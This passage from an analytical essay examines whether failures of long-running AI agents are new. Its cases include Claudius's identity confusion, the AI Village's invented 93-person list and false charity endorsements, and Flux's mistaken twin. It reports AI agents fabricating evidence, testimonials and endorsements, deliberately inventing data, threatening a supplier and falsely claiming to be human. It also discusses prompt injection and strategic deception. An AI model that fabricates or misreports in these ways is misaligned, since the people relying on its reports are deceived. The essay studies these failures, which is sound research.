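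Two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, make a system prone to such accidents. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary from a US health agency, describes interactive complexity as a state in which no operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. Tight coupling means that a change in one part affects the next before anybody can intervene. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) applies Perrow's theory to AI, including his claim that major accidents are nearly unavoidable in systems with these properties "if they are run long enough".

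An agent like Claudius has both properties to some degree. Its notes, customers and partly staged setting could interact in ways nobody had planned, and each reply became part of the input for the next. The design didn't require it to wait for a person to check whether Sarah existed.

An accident that happens only after a long run is not necessarily a system accident. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes how, in the last days of the Gulf War, a Patriot missile defence system failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers at a US barracks in Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the software made the system's tracking less precise the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the system for so long without a restart. A short test might well have missed the error, but the cause of the failure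 was already known and understood.

Whether a system accident is a new kind of failure depends on which of the four tests one applies. On the predictability test it is new by definition, at least the first time, because the designers did not foresee the interaction. Once they understand the accident, a repeat would be an ordinary component failure. It also matters whose foresight counts. *EAIR* (2026), a study of teams of agents in companies, points out that organisation theorists had anticipated several of its categories of failure, including groupthink and normal accidents.

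The cause test is harder to apply because each fault is old, but their interaction is a process that no single fault contains. Under the strict version of the test, an accident is new only if a researcher could not have written the same combination of faults into a prompt on the first day. An accident that needed only an imaginary colleague, a misleading instruction and a doubtful customer would not be new, since all three would fit on one page. An accident might be new if the faults interacted through weeks of rewritten notes. The symptom test gives no general result, since a system accident can end in an ordinary problem, such as a late delivery, or in something nobody has seen before.

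A particular system accident counts as an old kind of failure under the remedy test, because repairing the faults that produced it would prevent it. Perrow, however, was concerned with system accidents as a class. As long as parts still fail occasionally, other combinations of faults remain possible, and a new safeguard can create more of them because it adds another part. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) proposes that a network of models could fail even if every model were perfectly aligned. Such a failure would be new under the remedy test, but the proposal is a hypothesis about groups and does not help explain the failures of an agent running a shop alone.

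### When a label explains a failure

One objection to both the reductive and the middle view is that naming a failure does not explain it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s AI utterly fails at running a business* (2025) reports that Claudius "hallucinates profusely". The word "hallucinates" applies equally to the made-up payment account and the made-up conversation with Sarah, but it does not explain why the first remained a business error while the second led to a night of quarrelling and a claim to be human.

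The same event can also easily be labeled in different ways. Wang and colleagues apply their categories to incidents from *Agents of Chaos*, although two of their examples don't match any of that study's case titles. They attribute Ash's growing concessions over the published names to errors accumulating in its history, whereas Shapira and colleagues suspect training for helpfulness. Wang and colleagues attribute the overloaded mail server to a memory limit, whereas Shapira and colleagues attribute it to a missing self-model. All four explanations sound reasonable, so a label that fits an event is only weak evidence of its cause.

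*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* measured how closely two AI models agreed when they independently classified the same mistakes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.66 for broad families of mistake but only 0.30 for specific types. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the specific types.

A defender of the reductive view can reply that a label is useful if it predicts when a failure will occur and what will stop it. If sycophancy explains the discounts, they should become more common when customers press for them and rarer when the prompt tells the agent to hold firm. If long-context degradation explains the claims to be human, they should stop when the scaffold shortens the context or repeats near the end of it that the agent is a program. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* uses labels this way, matching each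 type of shortfall to changes in the scaffold.

If errors persist because nothing corrects them, agents should recover more often where the environment checks their work. *Locating Hidden Failures* reports results that fit this prediction. Software engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the error. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake, but they received less useful feedback and solved the task only 19% of the time.

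The same prediction fails for Claudius. An Andon Labs employee corrected it by saying that Sarah did not exist, but its claims then became more extreme. The episode seems to have ended because of the date, since Claudius seized on April Fool's Day as an explanation. A defender of the known-weakness explanation could add that models tend to defend their earlier statements, but that would need its own evidence. The explanation remains plausible but unproven until somebody can make the episode start and stop by changing one of the supposed causes.

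### Fundamental and contingent failures

Shapira and colleagues distinguish contingent failures, which come from immature design or tools, from fundamental ones, which come from the way current agents work. This distinction is separate from whether a failure is new, because a failure with a known cause may still be hard to fix.

Their main example of a fundamental problem is prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions contained in text it reads, such as an email. The model receives its owner's instructions and the email as tokens in the same context window, and it cannot reliably tell which tokens have authority. Shapira and colleagues call this "a structural feature, not a fixable bug". But the problem is old, and Bryan and colleagues list prompt injection through outside content among their existing failure modes.

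Failures can also be new to agents and easy to fix. When Shapira and colleagues first told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept replying to messages it had already answered. A chatbot that writes one reply and stops cannot make this mistake. The researchers fixed this by restricting the agent to unread emails.

Some failures are partly contingent and partly fundamental. For example, engineers can give an agent a private place to work, but the agent may still post a secret in a public channel if it doesn't keep track of who can read what. Shapira and colleagues warn that making agents more capable without solving the fundamental problems may widen the safety gap. Anthropic's optimism about the shop therefore depends on Claudius's mistakes being contingent, and the fact that the mistakes are familiar isn't enough to show that.

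## Identity confusion

Anthropic could suggest causes for the shop's losses, but it could not explain why Claudius claimed to be human on 31 March and 1 April 2025. Other agents have since made mistakes that look similar, such as attributing their own messages to somebody else. These cases probably don't share a single cause.

### Claudius on 31 March and 1 April

The episode began on the afternoon of 31 March, when Claudius reported its conversation with the imaginary Sarah. When a real Andon Labs employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". The argument continued overnight. At some point Claudius claimed to have signed its first contract in person at the Simpsons' address, and from then on it wrote as if it were human.

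The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius responded by trying to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

The episode ended when Claudius invented another story, after the employees' corrections had failed. Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day, and its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place. According to the notes, security staff told Claudius that somebody had modified it to believe it was human, as a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the baffled employees, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

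The system prompt called Claudius a digital agent but also gave it a name, an email address and a "home office". These details would suit a human shopkeeper and may have made it easier for Claudius to take on a human role. But they can't explain why the confusion began when it did, because Claudius had worked under the same instructions for weeks.

Anthropic does not claim to know what triggered the episode, but it compares Claudius's sudden suspicion of Andon Labs with its researchers' findings that models can be "too righteous and over-eager". That comparison may help explain Claudius's threat to change suppliers, but it does little to explain its claim about wearing a blazer.

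### Village agents that planned to turn up in person

The AI Village team writes that in early 2025 its agents "occasionally mistook themselves for humans" and planned events and experiments that they would attend in person. The team doesn't describe individual cases or count them. Some may have been milder than Claudius's case. People who write event plans usually assume the organiser will be there, and a model could copy this assumption without claiming to have a body.

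AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* describes a group of agents that needed to telephone a library about a venue, though none of them could make calls. Claude Opus 4 recognised this, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 asked the organisers to call for it. OpenAI's o3, which had falsely claimed to have a phone, insisted that it could handle the matter. For a while o3 also went by Olivia Zhao.

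Sonnet 3.7, the model behind Claudius, had run in the Village for over 200 hours by the time of the event, longer than Opus 4, and had named itself Claude Sinclair. It still asked a human to make the call, so a long run evidently doesn't always make this model lose track of what it can do. The comparison is loose, however, because Village agents could read messages from human visitors, some of whom reminded them of their limits.

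By late 2025, the agents were more often making a different mistake, assuming that they were in training or being tested. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that it was "December 31st, 2025 in this simulation". During the chess tournament, the same model seemed to hallucinate that a human operating its computer had become slow and needed coffee. In these cases the model also misdescribed its situation, but it didn't claim to be human.

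### Persona drift as a rival explanation

The reductive account explains Claudius's behavior as a hallucination about Sarah and then a failure to follow the system prompt. Another explanation is persona drift, in which the model moved away from its trained assistant character and began to write as somebody else. If so, Sarah and the blazer could both result from the same change.

A model can write as many characters because it first learns to continue text of every kind. Developers then train it to respond as a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) argues that this training ties the model only loosely to the assistant character. The study covered three models whose internal workings are open to researchers: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

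To measure drift, the researchers asked each model to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions as each one. While a model writes, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these for each character and for the model's ordinary responses as an assistant. They then subtracted the average of all the characters from the average for the assistant. The result is a direction in the space of activations, which they call the Assistant Axis. The further a response's activations lie along it, the more the response resembles the model's normal assistant behaviour.

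Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by pushing the models' activations along it. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally gave its real name and called itself a language model. When they pushed it away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. In another role it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma was more likely to claim to be something non-human. Qwen's invented lives resemble Claudius's claims, and producing them took only a short prompt and a change to the activations.

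The researchers also tested whether the models would drift without being forced to. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another AI model playing the user. In coding and writing help, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the normal range. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Typical triggers were emotional confessions and demands that the model reflect on its own nature.

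The model's position on the axis depended more on what the user had just written than on where the model had been before, so drift in these conversations was not simply a slow build-up. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. Earlier turns also shape what a user writes, however.

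Claudius fits this pattern only in part. Restocking and pricing are practical tasks, and tasks of that kind kept the models in the study close to their assistant character. The employees' remarks about clothes and deliveries pushed Claudius to consider its own nature, but they came after it had claimed to have visited the Simpsons' house. The overnight argument about Sarah might have started the drift, but Lu and colleagues did not test arguments of that kind, and they did not study Claude or any agent with tools.

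Their remedy, activation capping, prevents the activations from moving too far from the assistant end. If *h* is the model's activations at one layer, *v* is the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest permitted position, the rule is:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations lie along the axis. If it is below τ, the rule adds just enough of *v* to raise it to τ; otherwise the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Capping activations at several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that used a false persona, without lowering overall performance on tests of ability. Ordinary requests could also reverse drift. After a user had made Qwen play a dealer in inside information, practical questions about investing gradually brought it back towards the assistant persona.

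The method builds on the persona vectors that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, each of which represents a single trait instead of a whole character. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers describe a trait, collect two contrasting groups of responses, and take the difference between the groups' average activations. They can then monitor the trait, or suppress it by shifting the model's activations in the opposite direction. The traits Chen and colleagues studied included sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Persona drift and the known weaknesses may therefore partly overlap as explanations, since a model that moves away from its usual character could also become more likely to make things up.

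Other researchers have measured drift by studying what models write. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself. They suspected that the model paid less attention to its system prompt as the conversation grew longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) adds that drift may also occur because models are poor at suppressing competing material in their context, or because sycophancy leads them away from an assigned character.

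The best evidence about agents comes from Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*. They collected 57 real sessions of people working with coding agents, one of them 9,643 steps long. They copied the context at various points and added an unrelated question to each copy, such as which programming language the model liked best. They then compared the answer with the one the same model gave after meaningless filler text of equal length.

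After real work, a model that would normally deny having preferences might answer that it loved Python. On the long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like behaviour. But across the 57 sessions, the shift appeared within the first tenth of a session and then shrank slightly. Replacing the context with a summary made almost no difference. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored assistant-like behaviour in most models, though control tests suggested that it worked as a general reset rather than a specific correction for drift.

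The size of the effect is uncertain, because five AI judges disagreed about it and some found an average shift in the opposite direction. The models still answered questions about what they were with almost perfect accuracy, which is more relevant to Claudius. Long coding sessions changed their tone and stated preferences, but did not lead them to claim to be something else. If a long run by itself made agents claim to be human, some sign of it should have appeared in these sessions. Running a shop full of teasing customers may affect an agent differently.

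Persona drift therefore gives little support to the view that Claudius's failure was new. Researchers can produce it within eight to fifteen turns, although it isn't one of the four weaknesses in the reductive account. A claim to be human is also familiar on the symptom test, because people regularly ask chatbots to play human characters. Claudius was unusual in taking on the role without being asked and keeping to it when people objected, but nobody has yet shown that this required a month of operation.

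### The mistaken twin

An agent can also have an accurate idea of what it is but fail to recognise its own messages. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked Ash to contact Flux on Discord and compare notes about their recent projects. Discord labelled Flux's messages with Flux's user ID, and when Flux read them back, it mistook them for messages from another copy of itself. It concluded that it was "the same agent in two session contexts" or had a twin made from the same files. It then began posting its source code in the channel so that it and the supposed copy could compare.

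Ash correctly recognized that Flux was reading its own messages, but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux realized its mistake and ended the conversation.

Shapira and colleagues argue that this sort of situation has "no single-agent analog". An ordinary chatbot is indeed unlikely to make the mistake, because its conversation format marks which turns are its own. However, the supposed twin consisted entirely of Flux's messages. A single agent might make the same error if a channel returned its messages under an unfamiliar label, so the error may depend on the channel rather than on a second agent.

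Flux's guess also had some basis. OpenClaw can run scheduled jobs in separate sessions and send their results to a chat channel, so another session could have posted under Flux's name. Flux had too little information to rule this out quickly, but posting its code was a poor way to check.

The failure is new compared with those of chatbots, but it did not depend on a long run. A tester could check for it by putting half a page of wrongly labelled messages into a prompt and seeing whether a model recognised them. Under the strict version of the cause test, it is therefore an old kind of failure in a setting few people had thought to test.

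### Messages that Claude Opus 4.5 disowned

A case from the Village in August 2026 depends more on memory. In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, floomf2653 reconstructed it from the Village's recordings. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed mana, the currency of the prediction market site Manifold, and was struggling to repay it. Claude Opus 4.5, whose own goal was to gain newsletter subscribers, was passing messages between Opus 4.6 and several Manifold users.

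On 6 August, somebody broke into Opus 4.6's Manifold account and sent away most of its mana. Later that afternoon, one user asked Opus 4.5 to tell Opus 4.6 to send everything it had left to the lender. Opus 4.5 passed the request on to the other agents and repeated it to a second user. Opus 4.6 refused. Opus 4.5 reported the refusal to two people but did not tell the second user, so that conversation ended with Opus 4.5 apparently supporting the demand.

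By the next morning, the agents believed that outsiders were running a pressure campaign against Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2, another agent, had done much to spread this story. Opus 4.5 then found messages in the conversation with the second user that contradicted it. "I don't remember sending those specific messages," it reasoned, and it began to suspect that somebody had hacked or impersonated it. Three of the agents later drafted a post that presented the impersonation as fact.

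The Village's own records support part of this account. *Claude Opus 4.5*, AI Digest's profile page for the agent, confirms that the agent announced it had been impersonated, and adds that a reader later attributed this to "a context gap". The page doesn't establish which explanation is right, and another AI model wrote its summary of the agent's history, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. floomf2653's account is easier to check because it quotes the agents' reasoning and links to the recordings, but it warns that the times are approximate. One passage also gives 5 August as the date of events that the rest of the account places on the 6th.

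The way Village agents remember makes this explanation plausible. Kozobarich writes that an agent can often catch a mismatch within a session by checking its log of actions. After enough summaries, only the conclusions remain, and an agent that finds a gap may invent a plausible account of it. Opus 4.5's notes apparently contained a conclusion about a pressure campaign but no record that Opus 4.5 had passed on the demand. But floomf2653 infers this from the order of events and doesn't quote the notes Opus 4.5 had that morning.

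Opus 4.5 had also made the reverse mistake. According to its profile, it often ended a session one step early, for example by typing an email without clicking Send, and it once suspected that it had reported posting a reply when it hadn't. In both kinds of mistake, its account of its actions didn't match its mailbox or message history.

None of the four known weaknesses explains the August case well. Long-context degradation affects text that is still in the context, but the record of these messages was probably missing from it. The suspicion of hacking also had some basis, since somebody had broken into a colleague's account the day before. A careful human with incomplete notes might have suspected the same thing, but would also have checked the sent messages against the previous day's log.

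This is the strongest candidate for a new kind of failure among the identity cases. It required an agent to act in the world, lose its record of the action and later come across the result. A tester could imitate the final step by giving a model incomplete notes and an inbox. But the agent's notes were incomplete because its own summaries had left things out, and it would have been hard to predict which omission would matter.

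### Replaying a failure with one part removed

An experiment on another agent shows how researchers could test these explanations. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated Paul, a personal assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and a version of OpenClaw. A regular scheduled message, called a heartbeat, prompted Paul to check whether anything needed attention. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, Paul answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. It also claimed it could not message the user on Discord, though they were talking there at the time.

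Fraile Navarro tested the obvious explanation, that repeated automatic messages had gradually displaced the character, and found no failures in 46 trials. The trials used the same version of the model, kept Paul's description in the system prompt, and included a word-for-word replay of the original conversation.

He then found a fault in the scaffold, which supplied Paul's description when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. In one test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the conversation history stayed intact. When Fraile Navarro reproduced this fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed, compared with none of the 20 that kept the description on every turn. A single heartbeat could cause a failure, and fifteen made one no more likely. In every session where he restored the description, the agent resumed its identity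 as Paul.

The missing description alone was not enough to cause this failure. When a friendly exchange with a human replaced the heartbeat, none of 20 sessions failed this way. The heartbeat differed from that exchange in both form and content, so it is unclear which mattered. Fraile Navarro also ran the heartbeats in quick succession, so the experiment can't rule out effects that take days to develop.

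Paul's confusion had looked like a product of long operation, but it came from a software fault that took effect on the second turn. The same fault probably doesn't explain why Claudius claimed to be human. Without its description, Paul went back to being Claude, an AI assistant, which suggests that Claudius would also have called itself Claude if its system prompt had gone missing.

The study also gives a reason to doubt apparent recoveries. In 13 of 37 failed sessions, the agent resumed normal conversation after the user contradicted it. In a larger set of follow-up tests, Fraile Navarro asked agents whom he was talking to. Only one of the 18 that had resumed normal conversation in this way answered as Paul, compared with all 17 that had kept their description. Anthropic judged that Claudius had recovered because it resumed normal work and stopped claiming to be a person, but this doesn't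 show how it would have answered a direct question about itself.

Researchers could test Claudius in a similar way by running the same model many times from the context saved just before it mentioned Sarah. They could then remove one element at a time: the weeks of notes, the mismatch between Slack and email, the "home office", or the employee's correction. They could also replace the notes with unrelated text of the same length, as Ding, Yu and colleagues did, to separate the effect of length from that of content. If Claudius still claimed to be human when given only a page of recent messages, the month of operation would be irrelevant. If the claims stopped only when the real notes were removed, the case for a failure specific to long runs would be much stronger.

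The number of replays matters because the episode may have been rare. A failure that occurs in 5% of replays has about a 9% chance of never appearing in 46 attempts, and one that occurs in 1% has a 63% chance. So researchers would also need to start some replays later, after the first mention of Sarah or the claim about the Simpsons' house, to find when the agent became likely to adopt a human role.

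Flux's case needs a simpler test, which would replay the same conversation with a prompt that clearly marks Flux's messages as its own. Removing Ash's messages would show whether the confusion required a second agent. For Opus 4.5, researchers could add a line to its notes recording that it had passed on the demand. In separate replays, they could remove the agents' shared story about a pressure campaign or the memory of the real break-in. If the added line alone stopped the accusation, the missing record would be the likely cause. If the accusation stopped only when the story was removed, the story would matter more than the gap in memory.

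## Invented narratives

Claudius's story about the imaginary Sarah caused trouble for about a day, but some false stories in the AI Village lasted longer, and several agents acted on them together. One explanation is that such a story is nothing more than repeated hallucination, because a model that states one falsehood will state others. Alternatively, an agent may hallucinate once, and the falsehood then persists in its notes and messages. Details that stay the same across retellings would suggest the second explanation, because a model that invents the story afresh each time should vary them.

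### The 93-person contact list

In May 2025, the Village agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 was assigned to find a venue and soon invented a budget for it. After about three weeks, the organisers told the agents to stop looking and pick a park. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then made a sign-up form, and o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people. So far, o3's inventions were ordinary hallucinations, which a chatbot can produce in a single reply.

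o3 told Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list. Sonnet 3.7 misunderstood the instruction and created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. A chatbot that misread an instruction would have given a useless reply, but Sonnet 3.7 left behind a file whose name suggested that somebody had once exported 93 contacts.

Soon all four agents believed in the list. The AI Village team blames "sycophantic agreement", but simple trust would have had the same result, since an agent has little reason to doubt a colleague who mentions a mailing list. AI Digest observes that the other agents tended to take claims at face value and write them into their notes. These notes then made the belief last. The figure of 93 supports the idea that the belief spread from agent to agent, because four models are unlikely to have invented the same number independently.

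The agents spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people told them repeatedly that it had never existed. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline with a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, adds that o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that weren't there. A hash is a code computed from a file's contents, so o3 was inventing evidence that the list existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk. Sonnet 3.7 made a similar list that included three venues, and o3 eventually added some local media outlets.

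One of the organisers, Adam, also told the agents that no sign-up responses had gone missing. He suspected that one of them had hallucinated the responses "and then you all recorded it to your memory". The agents eventually accepted that the list had never existed, after each had spent more than eight hours on it. The order of events is uncertain because the timeline puts the search for the list a week before the agents chose a park, while the recap puts it afterwards.

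Sycophancy does not explain why the agents resisted correction for so long, since an agent eager to please should have given in to the humans. Kozobarich describes an incident, possibly this one, in which agents spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated and then interpreted a human correction as gaslighting. Their logs of a long search and a discussion of whether the document was real proved only that they had searched, not that the document existed. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 later wrote a history of the Village that praised the agents for trusting "their collective experience over official pronouncements".

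### From a rejection to a global deployment

In the autumn of 2025, the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. According to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, one charity, Heifer International, sent Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a rejection each.

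Opus 4.1 understood its rejection correctly. Sonnet 4.5 recognized that Heifer had declined but reasoned that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool". In its email, Heifer said only that it couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Sonnet 4.5's mistake resembles what *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) calls an intrinsic hallucination, a statement that contradicts the text in the model's prompt.

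Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and that this was "social proof". The others accepted this, including Opus 4.1, which had received a rejection of its own. As with the contact list, either sycophancy or ordinary trust could explain their agreement. According to Kozobarich, the agents also wrote the supposed validation into memory as something to include in all future outreach. An agent that followed these notes would then spread the false claim.

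The claim grew over tens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, when in fact o3 had. It later credited the testing to Heifer's senior director. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed that Heifer had adopted the tool, and it invented one or two more charities that were about to do so. Opus 4.1 eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Another email claimed that Heifer was using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

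Each exaggeration built on earlier ones but was a new false statement with different details, so copying cannot explain this growth. Forgetting doesn't explain it either, because when Tekofsky checked Opus 4.1's notes, they contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. Tekofsky suggests "doublethink", in which a model holds two contradictory beliefs without noticing the conflict. That describes the behaviour well, but it doesn't explain why the agent kept choosing the more flattering belief.

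The agents' next goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game, and they emailed games journalists and podcast hosts about it. This time, no misread reply had given them a false starting point. Most of the Claude agents were accurate at first but began making false claims after about five to ten emails. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using the game as a warm-up activity, and Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and user numbers. Sonnet 4.5 was inaccurate from the start, claiming to have followed one journalist's channel "for years".

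Across the two campaigns, the agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, most of them containing false claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses. GPT-5's seven emails showed the same pattern as the Claude agents' emails, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's seven were truthful. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that promoting something leads some models to exaggerate, even without a shared false belief. A tester could probably find this tendency by asking a model to write ten promotional emails in a row.

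### Stated intentions to fabricate

False claims that serve an agent's goal raise the question of whether it is lying. In 2025, Tekofsky reported that the Village had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours without a "smoking gun", meaning an agent that stated in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then lied. The reasoning behind the Heifer emails contained no such statement. When Sonnet 3.7 made up its user numbers, it wrote in its reasoning only that it wanted figures "to demonstrate relevance".

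The AI Village team later reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning. It found 64, about one in 1,700, in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so, for example by reporting a fake web address or an action it had never taken. The team does not explain how it searched or what it counted as an intention, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often agents fabricate deliberately. The count may also miss cases, because a summary can leave out an intention that was in the full reasoning, and a model may fabricate something without writing down its plan.

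These 64 cases don't fit the usual meaning of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* defines it as producing "overconfident, plausible falsehoods". A model that decides to make up a web address isn't overconfident, because it has recognised that it lacks the real one. Giving the model more knowledge, or training it to admit uncertainty about facts, might therefore not change the behaviour.

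Smith and Chughtai (2025) separate hallucination from strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve some outcome. They also recognise that a model can say something it knows to be false without intending to deceive anyone. A fabricated address could be either of these, depending on why the agent supplied it. Deliberate fabrication is therefore missing from the list of four known weaknesses, but this doesn't make it a product of long runs, since an agent could decide to fabricate something and do so within a single reply.

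### Placeholders that lose their labels

Some of o3's false stories may have started as deliberate inventions with no intent to deceive. When o3 had trouble creating a Twitter account, it proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. This is a common and often sensible way to keep working. But when the agent later condenses its notes, it may keep the name and drop the remark that it is fake.

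The Village team tested this explanation by comparing how often o3 and the other agents invented placeholder data and then forgot that it was fake. Tekofsky reports that o3 did this "a lot" and that no other agent had the habit, but gives no figures. In one example, o3 invented a human named Alex Doe when the team gave agents fresh memories and asked them to make personal websites. The invention clearly didn't depend on a long history, but forgetting that it was invented requires at least one round of condensing.

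Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, studied a similar loss under controlled conditions. Two commercial memory programs, mem0 and LangMem, extract facts from conversations and store them for later. Kwon gave them a casual remark that someone named Alice had become an administrator. Both programs turned the remark into a statement of fact in every trial, while a program that stored the conversation word for word never did.

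Kwon then had five models decide whether to grant Alice access to various resources, which she was entitled only to view. When the note read "Alice's clearance is admin", every model wrongly granted 81% of the requests. The rate was between 0% and 40% when the note read "probably an admin", and at most 1% when it described the claim as recorded but never verified. Naming the source of the claim generally made much less difference than hedging it.

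An honest mistake could cause the same problem. If Alice had lost her administrator role in a conversation that the memory program never received, the old fact stayed in storage and the agent granted about 70% of her requests. Giving the agent a reliable staff directory to check eliminated the errors in the three models that Kwon tested this way. The scenarios were small and hand-built, and they involved doubtful claims rather than invented ones. But they show that a single rewrite can remove the doubt attached to a claim, so o3 could have lost its labels without running for weeks.

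*ConsistencyGate* (2026) points out that once a false fact is in memory, even a perfect search tool will retrieve it, because it is as relevant as a true one would be. It proposes asking the model several times whether the original text supports a fact before storing it, which reduced false memories on three benchmarks. This check might have stopped o3 from storing its list, but it would probably have failed for the other agents, because they could cite o3's message as support.

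Whether these memory errors count as a known weakness depends partly on what they are called. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) classifies false or wrongly altered memories as a type of hallucination. *HaluMem* (2025) also uses the word, but tests separately for errors in extracting memories, updating them and answering questions from them. The separate tests are more informative than the shared name because they can show at which step an error occurred. An agent that accurately reads a false note, for example, makes no new error in reading it.

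### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Language models also build on their own mistakes within a single reply. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that are hard to answer without several steps of reasoning, such as whether 9,677 is a prime number. The models usually began with yes or no and then justified that answer. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 was not prime and then claimed that it equals 13 × 745.

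When the researchers asked about such justifications separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as false and GPT-4 identified 87%. Most of the false justifications therefore did not come from a lack of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn to write text consistent with what came before, even when that was their own mistake. Asking the models to reason step by step made wrong answers much rarer, but the remaining wrong answers usually still came with false claims that the model could identify as false. The same tendency may help explain why Claudius defended its story about Sarah after an employee corrected it.

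Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how one false claim affects the next in longer answers. The measure is a relative risk, where U is a claim that the evidence does not support and S is a claim that it does:

relative risk = P(next claim is U | this claim is U) / P(next claim is U | this claim is S)

A relative risk of 1 would mean that an unsupported claim does not change the chance that the next claim is unsupported. In the Qwen3 family of open models, the relative risk rose from 1.08 for the smallest model tested to 1.71 for one about thirteen times larger. Over the same range, the chance of an unsupported claim following a supported one fell from 74% to 29%. These figures imply that the chance after an unsupported claim also fell, from about 80% to 50%. Larger models therefore improved more at avoiding a first unsupported claim than at recovering from one.

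Hard topics could also produce such runs of errors, so Chakrabarti intervened while the models were writing. Between two claims, the intervention steered the model away from words whose probabilities differed unusually from a stronger model's, while keeping the average difference the same. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second fabrications, which suggests that at least part of the chain is causal.

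### False beliefs that pass between agents

The Village stories also spread from one agent to another, and several research groups have tried to reproduce this. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual questions, first alone and then after other agents had argued for a wrong answer. GPT-5 then abandoned 27% of its correct answers, and Qwen3-32B abandoned 69%.

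The researchers then condensed the discussion into a summary and asked each model again without the group. Twelve of the 13 models abandoned fewer correct answers than before, so summaries do not always strengthen false beliefs. GPT-5 abandoned only 3%. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which abandoned 85%, up from 62%.

This result seems to conflict with Kwon's, but the two tests involved different kinds of knowledge. Xu and colleagues used questions that the models could already answer, so a model could return to what it had learned in training once the group was gone. No model could learn from its training whether o3 had a mailing list or what Heifer had written in an email. For such facts, an agent depends on its notes, its colleagues and whatever it can look up.

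In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the contact list. They wrote 540 false claims about things that don't exist and gave each claim to a group of six agents. They instructed one agent to promote the claim, and the other five had to judge it for themselves. In each of ten rounds, the agents searched a simulated web, exchanged messages and updated private notes. An agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could find.

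When the researchers asked models about the claims directly, the models accepted at most 9% of the claims. After ten rounds in a group, between 34% and 96% of the honest agents accepted the claim, depending on the model and on who could message whom. Acceptance rose from 0.6% to an average of 40% for Claude Opus 5, and from 2.6% to 50% for GPT-5.5. It stayed high even when honest agents published no articles.

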